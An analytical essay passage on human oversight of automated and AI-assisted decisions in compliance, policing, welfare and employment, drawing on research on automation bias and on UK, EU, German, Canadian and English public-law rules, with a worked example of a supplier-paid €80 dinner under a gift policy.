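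Detroit went further, revising its procedures after Woodruff's arrest and agreeing in a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams not to arrest anyone based solely on a match or on a lineup that directly follows one. The settlement's rule is more useful than the label because it specifies what doesn't count as corroboration. Searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Fewer searches expose fewer people to false matches, but the figure doesn't show whether officers have become better at rejecting them.

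### Green's argument that review can protect bad systems

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. All 41 assumed that people can reliably oversee algorithms, but Green concluded that most research contradicted this assumption.

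He argues that such policies can fail and also do harm. When the public objects that a system is inaccurate or unfair, an agency can answer that a person makes the final decision. This weakens the objection without improving the system. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the reviewer, who had little say in choosing or designing the system. After Robert Williams's arrest, Detroit's police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and the department disciplined the detective, although the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

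Green finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence. He also objects to guidance that treats reviewers' frequent agreement with a system as a sign of automation, because it encourages overrides, and he thinks an agency should improve or stop using a system that needs constant correction.

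The Allegheny study is important counterevidence, which Green acknowledges. More recently, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters' review improved the gender fairness of AI recommendations. On a measure where higher is fairer, the recommendations scored at most 0.699 alone and 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a general conclusion about human review may be impossible.

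Green also argues that evaluating an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, because agencies adopt algorithms that outperform their staff. This is persuasive for predictions of whether a defendant will return to court, which nobody can check in advance. It is much less persuasive for the €80 dinner, because reading a bill is easier than finding the suspicious one among 100,000. Allegheny's score was also a prediction, but the fault was in recorded facts that staff could look up.

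Green's critique therefore applies most strongly where a reviewer has nothing to compare the output with. He wants agencies to publish evidence that their form of review works and to obtain public approval before using the system. He doesn't recommend removing reviewers and letting the algorithm decide alone. Getting approval for every tool could be slow, but the demand for evidence is reasonable. Even a reviewer who catches a third of errors may be worth employing, provided the agency doesn't claim that the errors the reviewer misses are safe.

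### Conditions under which review has helped

Staff in Allegheny could still open the county's records, which contained the correct family history even when the score did not reflect it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that staff had this access and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who join later may never learn that skill unless the county sometimes has them assess cases without a score.

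A warning about a particular case can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on assessments by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't test the two aids separately, and the light would presumably be green if all three rating models missed an error.

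*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. Berger (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a stricter arrangement on ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and misinformation detection. A person and an AI judged each case separately, and a second person decided when the two disagreed. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than letting one person accept or reject the AI's advice.

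For the gift rule, one officer would read the bill, the guest list and the employee's explanation without knowing whether the software had flagged the dinner. A second officer would settle any disagreement between the first officer and the software. The first officer would also have to review some files that the software had passed, because otherwise the officer could guess that every dinner had been flagged. The company would have to pay for these extra reviews, and the second officer would never see a case in which the first officer and the software both mistakenly counted a shared bill as one person's gift.

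## The argument for reserving determinations to accountable people

Human review costs money and misses many errors, so anyone who wants people to make determinations needs a better reason than a belief that people are more accurate. The usual reason concerns what an organisation owes to those it binds. The argument has four steps:

1. Applying a written policy can require interpretation that no check fixed in advance settles.
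2. Whoever binds another person under a policy owes that person reasons drawn from the policy, and must be able to answer for them.
3. An automated system cannot answer in that way.
4. Therefore, an indicator should bind only when an accountable decision-maker adopts it after judging the case.

Being accountable for a decision involves more than explaining it. An employee who receives a warning over the €80 dinner can question the compliance officer, who may have to defend the finding on appeal, admit a mistake or lose the power to decide. A language model can generate text that reads like the officer's reasons, but it cannot be held to account in any of these ways.

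### Rules that leave little to interpret

Taken literally, the conclusion would stop a computer from rejecting a late form. Suppose applications close at midnight on 31 March and the server records one at 9.14 a.m. on 2 April. An official who reviewed the file would learn nothing more about whether it was late. This example is consistent with Premise 1, that applying a policy *can* require interpretation. But the premise supports the conclusion only for some policies, not for every policy it covers.

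Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An administrative act is a binding decision in an individual case. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the facts are clear, such as the compliance officer's choice of sanction. A margin of judgement is latitude, which courts review only in part, in applying an open term such as "suitable" to a candidate for a civil service post.

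Most German states have adopted the same rule, according to *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (Guckelberger, 2024). Tax and social security law is more permissive, allowing full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority itself chooses whether to automate. *Germany* (2026), an account of automated administration there, explains that the tax code and section 35a use different phrases for full automation, but the phrases have the same meaning.

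Section 35a doesn't specify who decides that a case involves no discretion. The legislature partly decides this when it permits automation for a type of decision. But Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, a provision on the fee that funds public broadcasting, permits automated notices only where there is no discretion or margin of judgement. The broadcaster therefore has to decide which of its notices qualify. A bill for the standard fee is easy to classify, while a request for exemption on grounds of hardship probably needs an official. A court can correct the broadcaster's classification, but only if somebody challenges a notice.

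A rule can also require interpretation without giving anyone discretion. German courts review the meaning of most open terms in full, so an authority that applies one usually has no margin of judgement. South Africa's High Court gave "income" a definite meaning in the grant regulations and left officials no latitude, yet the bank check misapplied it. A test like section 35a's might not have stopped that check. A safer test would also require that someone with authority has settled what the term means, and that the available data can show that a case meets it.

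Even applying a deadline can require human judgment. Under Section 32 of the same German act, people who missed a statutory deadline through no fault of their own can apply to have it reopened. A computer can reject a late form, but a person has to decide whether a week in hospital excuses the delay.

In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that AI systems contain too many models and datasets, and change too often, for human experts to keep them compliant with regulation. They propose an "Inspector" program that diagnoses violations and a "Mechanic" program that repairs them, for example by filtering training data or retraining a model. The two would run in a loop until the Inspector found no violation. Marino and Lane want the repaired system to be ready for automatic deployment, because waiting for a person to test it would delay the correction.

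Marino and Lane concede that the plan depends on compliance questions having objectively right answers, and that real "gray areas" would jeopardise its value and viability. Such areas exist. One of their own examples is a provision of the EU's AI Act that, in their paraphrase, requires datasets to be "reasonably free from errors", and somebody has to decide how many errors are reasonable.

The proposal can still be useful, because a developer can let software repair its own product without binding anyone else. If the Inspector wrongly clears a system, a regulator can still find a breach. But Marino and Lane suggest that a regulator might operate the Inspector. If the regulator treated the Inspector's output as its own finding, the argument for an accountable decision-maker would apply.

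### Consistency, noise and individual justice

Critics of premise 2 can argue that an organisation's main duty is to treat people alike, and that individual judgement makes this harder. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgements of the same case "noise". Executives at an insurance company expected any two underwriters' prices for the same risk to differ by about 10%. When underwriters priced identical risks, the typical difference was 55% of the two prices' average, as when one quotes $9,500 and another $16,700.

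Other professions show similar variation. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence* reports that programmers' estimates of the time needed for the same project differed by a median of 71%. When pathologists assessed the same biopsy twice, the correlation between their two judgements was only 0.63, where perfect agreement would give 1. According to Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025), Sunstein considers freedom from noise and bias the two main advantages of algorithms.

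The two kinds of error combine in a simple formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose officers value a gift correctly on average, but their valuations have a standard deviation of €20. Their mean squared error is 400. Software that always values the gift €10 too high does better, with a mean squared error of 100. Software that always values it €30 too high does worse, with a mean squared error of 900, although it is perfectly consistent. South Africa's bank check had almost no noise, since it would have refused the applicant with the funeral money every time.

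Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that adding a person can make decisions worse. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, which had bound judges, were only advisory. Huq treats the guidelines as a simple algorithm and the judges' new freedom as human review. Differences between judges' sentences then increased sharply and almost doubled in some places. One study found that a defendant assigned to a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer, and some research found wider racial disparities. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers made a risk tool's predictions less accurate by overriding them.

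The probation studies support his point directly. The sentencing example is weaker, because the guidelines were written rules that human judges applied both before and after 2005. It is evidence that binding rules reduce variation, and an organisation can reduce variation this way while people still apply the rules.

Huq also considers appeals, using the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake emerged only when one person looked into the result. Huq replies that people whom a system correctly refused will also appeal, and reviewers will believe some of them. Wealth or education may also be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case.

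The table illustrates the point with invented figures for two systems that each refuse 1,000 people. In both systems, 40% of these people appeal, and reviewers reverse 60% of the wrong refusals they see and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Accurate system | Inaccurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals before appeals | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong refusals appealed | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong refusals put right | 12 | 120 |
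| Correct refusals appealed | 380 | 200 |
| Correct refusals mistakenly reversed | 19 | 10 |
| Errors after appeals | 57 | 390 |

Appeals increase errors in the accurate system and greatly reduce them in the inaccurate one. But counting all errors equally can mislead. If refusing someone who qualifies is four times as bad as paying someone who doesn't, appeals reduce the accurate system's harm from 200 units to 171, even though its errors rise from 50 to 57.

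Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry performance standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his position as favouring better decisions, whether people or machines make them. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq adds that effective review must examine a tool's overall performance as well as individual cases. That would help future applicants, but a tool that meets Huq's standard can still wrongly refuse people. Someone in Taylor's position may be one of them, so she also needs a way to correct her own refusal.

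Huq's case for machines is also narrower than his title suggests. He considers them unsuitable for decisions with an ethical or other normative element, and he notes that most governmental uses of machine learning involve predictions, not findings about the past. He illustrates the difference with a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, while away, can reasonably believe the screen is blue at a given moment, whereas a friend who walks past and sees blue has a belief that depends on what the screen shows.

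A risk score based on other employees' conduct resembles the owner's belief, and the restaurant bill resembles the friend's belief. Huq accepts that the difference matters for deterrence, since punishing people on statistics alone gives them little reason to behave. He doubts that this gives an individual grounds to object, because deterrence is the state's concern. But an employee has an obvious objection to a warning based on what similar people usually do, because the warning is a finding that the employee did the same. Many compliance determinations are such findings, so Huq's argument about predictions doesn't easily apply to them.

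Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, identifies a further problem with relying on consistency. The rule "treat like cases alike" cannot be applied until someone decides which similarities count. The bank check consistently treated R400 in wages and R400 towards a funeral as alike.

Binns contrasts consistency with individual justice, the idea that people should be assessed on their own circumstances rather than on generalisations about others. No predictive model fully achieves this, because a model gives the same output to everyone with the same recorded features. A person may come closer by looking at information the model does not use and by weighing mitigating circumstances. Solove and Matsumi (2024) similarly argue that automated decisions often give too much weight to what is easy to quantify, though they accept that people often review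 an algorithm's output badly.

Huq answers that human judgement also relies on generalisations, and that a machine can receive evidence about an individual. Both points are fair, and the human advantage is probably narrower than "treating people as individuals" suggests. An officer can ask why the money arrived and act on an answer that the form's designers did not anticipate.

The duty to give reasons still holds, because decisions can be consistent and also come with reasons. "Your form arrived on 2 April and the deadline was 31 March" is a reason drawn from the policy, and every late applicant can receive it. The evidence on noise counts against the conclusion's demand that someone judge each case afresh, at least where a fixed rule gives the right answer.

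### Who answers for an automated decision

An organisation might accept premise 3 and reply that the software doesn't have to answer for anything, because the organisation will. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, defend this view for American government agencies. Officials choose an algorithm's goal and can reject its output, change its design or switch it off. Agency heads already rely on subordinates whose work they endorse or can override, and Coglianese and Lehr see no categorical legal difference when the work comes from an algorithm.

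Some writers compare algorithms to measuring instruments. A food regulator that uses a thermometer to work out how cold to store fish has not handed its authority to the thermometer. In 2004, a federal appeals court allowed the Federal Communications Commission to rely on a private company, Arbitron, to measure local radio markets when applying limits on station ownership.

This reply shows a gap in the argument. Premise 3 may be true of the software, but the conclusion follows only if a person must have judged a particular case to answer for its determination. Under Australia's disability insurance law, that isn't necessary, because a program's action is treated as the chief executive's own. The chief executive can answer for the rule coded into the program without having read the claim.

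The comparison with instruments works less well for disputed terms. People rarely disagree about what a degree of temperature is, but the South African litigation was about what income is. In the Arbitron case, Arbitron supplied an indicator, but the court stressed that the commission remained "the sole arbiter" of whether a combination of stations served the public interest.

In *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* (2017), Coglianese and Lehr argue that agencies can meet conventional American standards for giving reasons by disclosing the basic goal an algorithm optimises. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2018), they similarly emphasise explaining the algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. Such an explanation can justify using the system, but it doesn't give the reason premise 2 requires, which is why the applicant's R2,400 in funeral money counted as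 income.

Responsibility can also disappear among the people who built and ran the system. If the €50 check produces an unjustified warning, the compliance manager, the supplier, the IT department and the programmer can each truthfully point to somebody else's choice, while the warning carries the name of the officer who clicked "approve".

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2016) describes how blame can fall on a person who had limited control over an automated system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. Elish developed the idea from accidents including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

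An officer who must clear 400 flags in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the screen shows only a score, the officer can't check the bill but will still be blamed for a bad warning. The Detroit detective disciplined over Robert Williams's arrest is a less clear example, because a detective can look for other evidence before seeking an arrest.

Elish's point therefore counts against Coglianese and Lehr, but also against a careless version of the conclusion that accountable people should make determinations. Putting an officer's name on every determination could create more crumple zones, much as Green warned that human oversight lets agencies shift blame to reviewers. The organisation should answer for the proxy, the threshold and the workload, since officers did not choose them, and officers for what they could examine and refuse.

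### A blocked payment, a parking fine and a dismissal

Volume and urgency are practical objections to having a person judge each case first. They have different force for different decisions.

Suppose a bank's software detects an unusual €2,000 transfer at 3 a.m. If the bank waits for an employee to investigate, the money may be gone. A provisional four-hour block would cost an honest customer €15 in inconvenience, while letting a fraud through would cost €2,000. By the earlier threshold formula, the bank should block the transfer if the probability of fraud exceeds 15 ÷ (15 + 2,000), or about 0.7%. Permanently closing the account would cost an honest customer €3,000 and raise the threshold to 60%, so evidence that easily justifies a temporary block can be far too weak to justify closure.

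The block takes effect before anyone has judged the case, so the conclusion as first stated would prohibit it. Prohibiting it seems wrong, since the bank is delaying a payment and has not found that the customer did anything dishonest. But a block that continues until the customer proves their innocence is no longer provisional in practice. The block should lapse unless an employee confirms it within a short, fixed time. The bank should also release a payment sooner if the delay could make the customer lose a home.

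If a driver pays for parking until 2 p.m. and a camera records the car leaving at 2.25, an official reviewing the fine would have almost nothing to decide. The notice can give the driver a complete reason, and the few difficult cases, such as a broken payment machine or a copied number plate, usually emerge only when the driver objects. This is a better objection to requiring an official to decide every fine than the number of fines. If a city issues a million fines a year and an official spends three minutes on each, the work takes 50,000 hours, or about 30 full-time staff, and fines of €30 would easily cover their salaries.

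The city can therefore issue the fine automatically, provided that objecting is easy and a person decides the objection. It should also check some fines that nobody contests, because Huq is probably right that better-off people are more likely to appeal. German law gives authorities discretion over whether to pursue a parking offence, so even a fine that looks entirely mechanical would fail section 35a's test if that section applied to fines.

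The invented company's software reports that an employee has accepted several gifts above the limit, and the company is considering permanent dismissal. Such cases are rare, and if one is urgent, the company can suspend the employee on full pay while it investigates, so neither volume nor urgency excuses it from having a person judge the case. Ten hours of an officer's time at €60 an hour costs €600, which is little compared with the loss of a job. The officer may have to decide whether separate gifts count together, whether the employee accepted one out of politeness and whether a warning would be enough. Whoever judges the case must be free to decide against dismissal.

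### Narrower conclusions

The argument doesn't justify requiring a person to decide every case. It does support four more limited conclusions:

- An indicator may bind without individual judgement if someone with authority has settled what the rule means, the data show whether the case meets it, and no choice about the consequence remains. A named office must answer for the check, and a person must decide any dispute.
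- An urgent measure may take effect before anyone judges the case if its effects are reversible and it soon lapses without a person's confirmation.
- Where the outcome depends on a disputed meaning, on blame or on the choice of sanction, an indicator should bind only after an accountable decision-maker has judged the case.
- Whoever adopts an indicator must have the evidence, time and power to reject it.

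Somebody still has to decide which of these conclusions covers a type of case, and that decision can require interpretation, as the dispute over "income" in South Africa showed. The office responsible for the written policy should therefore make the decision, not the people who configure the software, and should reconsider it when affected people raise a question of meaning that the check's designers did not anticipate.

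## What oversight under formal policy controls requires

The office responsible for a written policy can keep control of it only if the office knows which automated checks are running, which of the policy's words each check applies, and who may overrule each check. Ten controls serve this purpose, whether the indicator is a fixed test, a statistical score or a language model.

| Control | Purpose | Record it leaves | How it fails |
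|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a clause and version | Shows which words the check applies | Clause, policy version and check version for every output | The policy changes and the check doesn't |
| Stated weight | Stops a flag from becoming a presumption by habit | A sentence in the written procedure | A form or default setting gives the output more weight |
| Named decision-maker | Gives one person the power and duty to judge the case | Name, source of the power, documents opened | The person has only a score and a minute to read it |
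| Reasons from the policy | Lets others test the finding | Facts, clause, interpretation, choice of sanction | The officer pastes in the software's explanation |
| Rule for conflicting indicators | Stops staff from choosing the output they prefer | Both outputs and how the officer resolved them | One system overrides another without anyone noticing |
| Logged exceptions | Keeps departures from the policy visible | Who approved each one, why and until when | Exceptions grow into an unwritten policy |
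| Notice | Tells people what they can dispute | A dated copy of the notice | The notice gives a label and no facts |
| Appeal | Corrects errors in the first decision | New evidence and a fresh finding | The appeal officer runs the same check again |
| Change control | Stops programmers from changing the policy by accident | Who approved each change, and test results | A supplier's update installs itself |
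| Power to suspend | Limits the harm from a faulty check | Date, reason and list of affected cases | Nobody has the power, or there is no fallback |

### How the controls work

A check needs a link to a clause because either can change without the other. Suppose the invented company raises its gift limit from €50 to €60 in July and nobody updates the software. If every output shows the version of the clause behind it, the company can list the flags raised since July under the old limit and cancel the wrong ones. Weightmans' *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026) similarly advises healthcare providers that they may have to show at an inquest, months or even years later, which version of an AI tool was running and how it influenced a patient's care.

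The procedure can briefly state how much weight an output carries, for example "a flag is a reason to open a file and does not prove a breach". The forms have to match that statement, so the officer's screen should not open with "breach" already ticked.

The decision-maker needs the power to reject the output, an understanding of the policy and the software, the underlying documents, and time to read them. Spain's data protection authority applied a similar standard when it warned a company that planned to rank job applicants with AI. According to Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment*, it said that whoever decides must be able to reach an independent conclusion, not one predetermined by the tool's output. Reviewers must also be confident that they will not be penalised for an override, as Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has pointed out, according to Data Protection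 Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). A manager who sets staff a target for low override rates undermines that confidence.

Good reasons for a finding would still make sense if the software did not exist. "The supplier paid €80 for your dinner" is such a reason, whereas "Your risk score was 93" explains only why the officer opened the file.

Conflicts between indicators need a rule because the obvious shortcuts change the error rates. Suppose two checks each catch 90% of breaches and wrongly flag 5% of compliant cases, and their errors are independent. If either flag is enough, the company catches 99% of breaches but wrongly flags 9.75% of compliant cases. If it requires both, it wrongly flags 0.25% of compliant cases but catches only 81% of breaches. Either shortcut can be sensible for choosing which files to open, but the officer should go back to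 the documents to make the finding itself.

A log of exceptions lets the policy's owner see when the policy needs amending. If officers have excused ten employees who accepted a tea set out of politeness, the company should probably write that exception into its code of conduct so that other employees can read it.

Notice matters because people can't dispute something they don't know about. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in September 2026 that people may not know when AI influenced a decision about them. One of its examples is workplace monitoring that leads to unsubstantiated disciplinary action (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026, *AI & Human Rights*). Under a Spanish decree in force since 5 October 2026, employers must generally tell each employee in writing if they use algorithmic or automated decision-making (ADM) systems, Mondaq reports. But employees can't learn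 from a general notice why they received a particular warning. In its draft guidance, the ICO, the British regulator, wants organisations to explain the individual outcome, including which factors contributed and whether another organisation's data influenced it (*What are the ADM safeguards?*, 2026).

The same draft would give the officer reviewing a contested decision both the original facts and any new evidence from the person affected. South Africa's grant appeals, which excluded new evidence, would not have met that requirement. The reviewing officer should also be free to depart from the indicator and should not report to the officer who made the first decision.

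For change control, the company can keep a set of cases that officers have already decided and test each software update on them before installing it. Suppose 194 of 200 results stay the same and six change. A programmer can explain how the new code produced the six changes, but someone with authority over the gift rule has to decide whether the new results follow it.

If the update has already gone live with a fault, somebody must be able to stop it that day. Suspending the consequences is often enough, so that the software keeps flagging dinners but no flag can lead to a warning. The company then has to reopen the cases the faulty version affected, which it can find only if it recorded which version handled each case.

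### The €80 dinner, from flag to determination

This record covers a version of the dinner in which two checks disagree.

| Entry | Compliance officer's record |
|---|---|
| Case | Dinner on 12 May that a supplier paid for |
| Rule | Code of conduct, version 3, clause 4.2: "employees may not accept gifts worth more than €50 from suppliers" |
| Indicators | Bill check, version 7: flag, because the bill was €80. Per-head check, version 2: pass, because two people ate and €80 ÷ 2 = €40 |
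| Weight | A flag is a reason to open a file. Neither output proves anything about the gift |
| Decision-maker | The compliance officer, under section 2 of the disciplinary procedure |
| Evidence | Restaurant bill, guest list, supplier's email, employee's statement, compliance team's email of 4 March |
| Facts | The supplier paid for the employee and the employee's partner. Nobody from the supplier attended. The employee recorded the dinner the next day |
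| Employee's case | The employee's own meal cost €40, and the partner doesn't work for the company |
| Interpretation | The supplier invited the partner only because of the employee, so both meals were a gift to the employee. The gift was worth €80 |
| Exceptions | None applies, and nobody approved the dinner in advance |
| Finding | Breach of clause 4.2 |
| Sanction | Written warning. The email of 4 March told the employee that a partner's meal counts, so a reminder would be too light. The employee recorded the dinner promptly, so anything heavier would be too harsh |
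| Effect | The employee repays €80 and may not attend supplier events for six months |
| Appeal | Within 14 days, to the head of legal, who may consider new evidence and is not bound by this finding or by either check |
| Follow-up | The per-head check ignores who the diners were. The officer has referred this to the compliance manager |

The record would still support the finding without the rows on indicators and weight. Checking for this is a quick way to tell whether an officer's reasons come from the policy.

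The employee can also challenge individual statements in it. Suppose the employee finds a bank transfer showing that the partner paid the supplier €40 before the dinner. In that case, the supplier gave the couple only €40 in total, and the finding fails. An employee who had received only "NON-COMPLIANT, 93% confidence" would have had no reason to look for the transfer.

The head of legal might reasonably disagree with the officer and decide that the clause covers only what employees themselves eat and drink. In that case, the per-head check was correct for this dinner, the email of 4 March was wrong, and the company should look for other employees who relied on that email. If the officer's reading stands, the per-head check has probably passed other dinners that it should have flagged.

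### Meaningful human involvement in British law

Under British law, an organisation's duties when making a decision depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added Articles 22A to 22D to the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's data protection law, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation must give the person affected information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

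Britain therefore allows most solely automated decisions as long as these safeguards are in place, whereas the EU's Article 22 allows them only under an exception. Britain sets stricter conditions for sensitive data, such as health records. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) points out that Uber's deactivations would not necessarily have been lawful under Britain's more permissive approach.

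The statute doesn't list what makes involvement meaningful, except that anyone assessing it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. The regulator's draft, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), offers a fuller test. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
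- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person has to do this for every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. Designing the system doesn't count either, because that happens before any case exists. Under Australia's disability insurance law, by contrast, the chief executive exercises judgement once, in advance, and a program applies it.

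One of the draft's examples resembles the gift case. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. That seems right if the manager can ask why the employee was late and decide against a warning. The ICO doesn't mention either, and a manager who only confirms that the system counted correctly would not meet the draft's criteria.

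The draft also excludes some automated outcomes. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and software rejects the others, the ICO considers that a person made the decision and the software applied a simple rule. An employer might argue the same about automatic warnings for every bill above €50. South Africa's bank check also applied a limit that a minister had chosen, but the dispute was over what counted towards it. The final guidance would be safer if it confined the exclusion to rules whose terms need no interpretation.

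An employer whose HR manager is meaningfully involved in reviewing every warning no longer owes employees the four safeguards in Article 22C, although other legal rights remain. Yet experiments show that even attentive reviewers can miss many errors, and an employee whose manager missed one needs notice and an appeal as much as anyone. An organisation that wants its written policy to govern should offer both, whether or not a manager reviews the warnings.

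Organisations also tend to overestimate how much their staff are involved. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" in recruitment, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that many described their tools as decision support. Evidence from 30 employers doesn't establish how common this is.

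The guidance was not yet final in November 2026. The ICO published the draft on 31 March and closed the consultation on 29 May, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making*. DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced that the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September. ICO's *Technology*, the regulator's list of work in progress, gives winter 2026 as the publication date, and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still describes the guidance as forthcoming. Organisations should therefore treat the draft as a strong indication of the regulator's view. Article 22D also allows a minister, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations defining particular kinds of case as having or lacking meaningful involvement. A minister could use that power to settle hard cases, or to declare that a review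 with little substance is sufficient.

### EU and Canadian requirements

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly places duties on the companies that build high-risk AI systems. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

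Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses, which include recruitment and monitoring employees' behaviour. According to the National Law Review, AI-supported disciplinary decisions may count as high-risk even when a person formally makes the final decision. A language model that assessed employees' dinners against the gift rule could therefore be high-risk. The €50 check is probably not an AI system, because the act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Employees could get the same warning from either tool, so a company would be unwise to reserve good oversight for the language model.

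The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a set of answers from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July, postponed them from August 2026.

Regulators may enforce existing data protection law against employers sooner. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, chose automated decision-making in recruitment as the topic of its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. The action will focus on tools that screen candidates, the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the related right of access to information. National authorities join voluntarily, so its reach will depend on how many take part.

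Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. Adding a reviewer therefore doesn't take a system outside the rules, which avoids the British side effect. A department completes a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. At the two lower levels the system may decide without direct human involvement, while at the two higher levels a person must make the final decision. Departments must also give notice, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. The main weakness is that the department scores its own system, although it has to publish the result.

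The EU's Digital Services Act lets online platforms fully automate the first decision to restrict content but requires human involvement when users complain. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. This is realistic given that platforms report roughly 21 million restrictions a day. If users complained about one in 1,000 of them, staff would have 21,000 complaints a day to handle. However, one employee overseeing thousands of automated rejections might count as "supervision", and the requirement doesn't help users who never complain.

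### The duty to inquire into the system

These laws mostly concern a person's ability to reject an output in a particular case. An official may be able to do this without knowing how often the system is wrong. An older duty in English public law may fill this gap.

The duty comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976). A newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils in the short time before the school year began. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The minister ordered the council to carry out its predecessor's plan for comprehensive schools instead, which he could do only if the council was acting unreasonably. Lord Diplock held that a minister must ask the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" (quoted in *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*, 2023). The minister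 knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils adequately without them.

Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that the *Tameside* duty of reasonable inquiry extends to AI systems that assist officials. (Aziz Huq, who proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, is a different scholar.) Samiul Huq reasons that because the public authority remains legally responsible when AI only makes a recommendation, it needs a sufficient basis for relying on that recommendation. A machine-learning system's reliability depends on its training data, design and testing, none of which appears in the individual's file. So where AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much inquiry is enough depends on the statute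 and on how heavily the official relies on the system.

Courts apply the duty cautiously. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to look into. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. It will not intervene merely because further inquiry would have been sensible or desirable.

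The public lawyer Paul Craig doubts that this rationality test is adequate for AI. According to Samiul Huq, Craig thinks the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests more searching review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing test is flexible enough, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about that system becomes to a rational decision.

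Suppose three benefit offices refuse claims mainly because of a risk score. The first never asked about the score's error rate. The second accepted the supplier's tests, which used claimants in another country. The third tested the score on 50 local claims, enough to reveal only a very high error rate. The first office has probably breached the duty under the existing test, based on Samiul Huq's argument. The second and third made some inquiry, and a court might consider their efforts poor but not irrational. Craig's stricter review would matter most for those two. It would also require judges to assess statistical evidence, which they may do badly.

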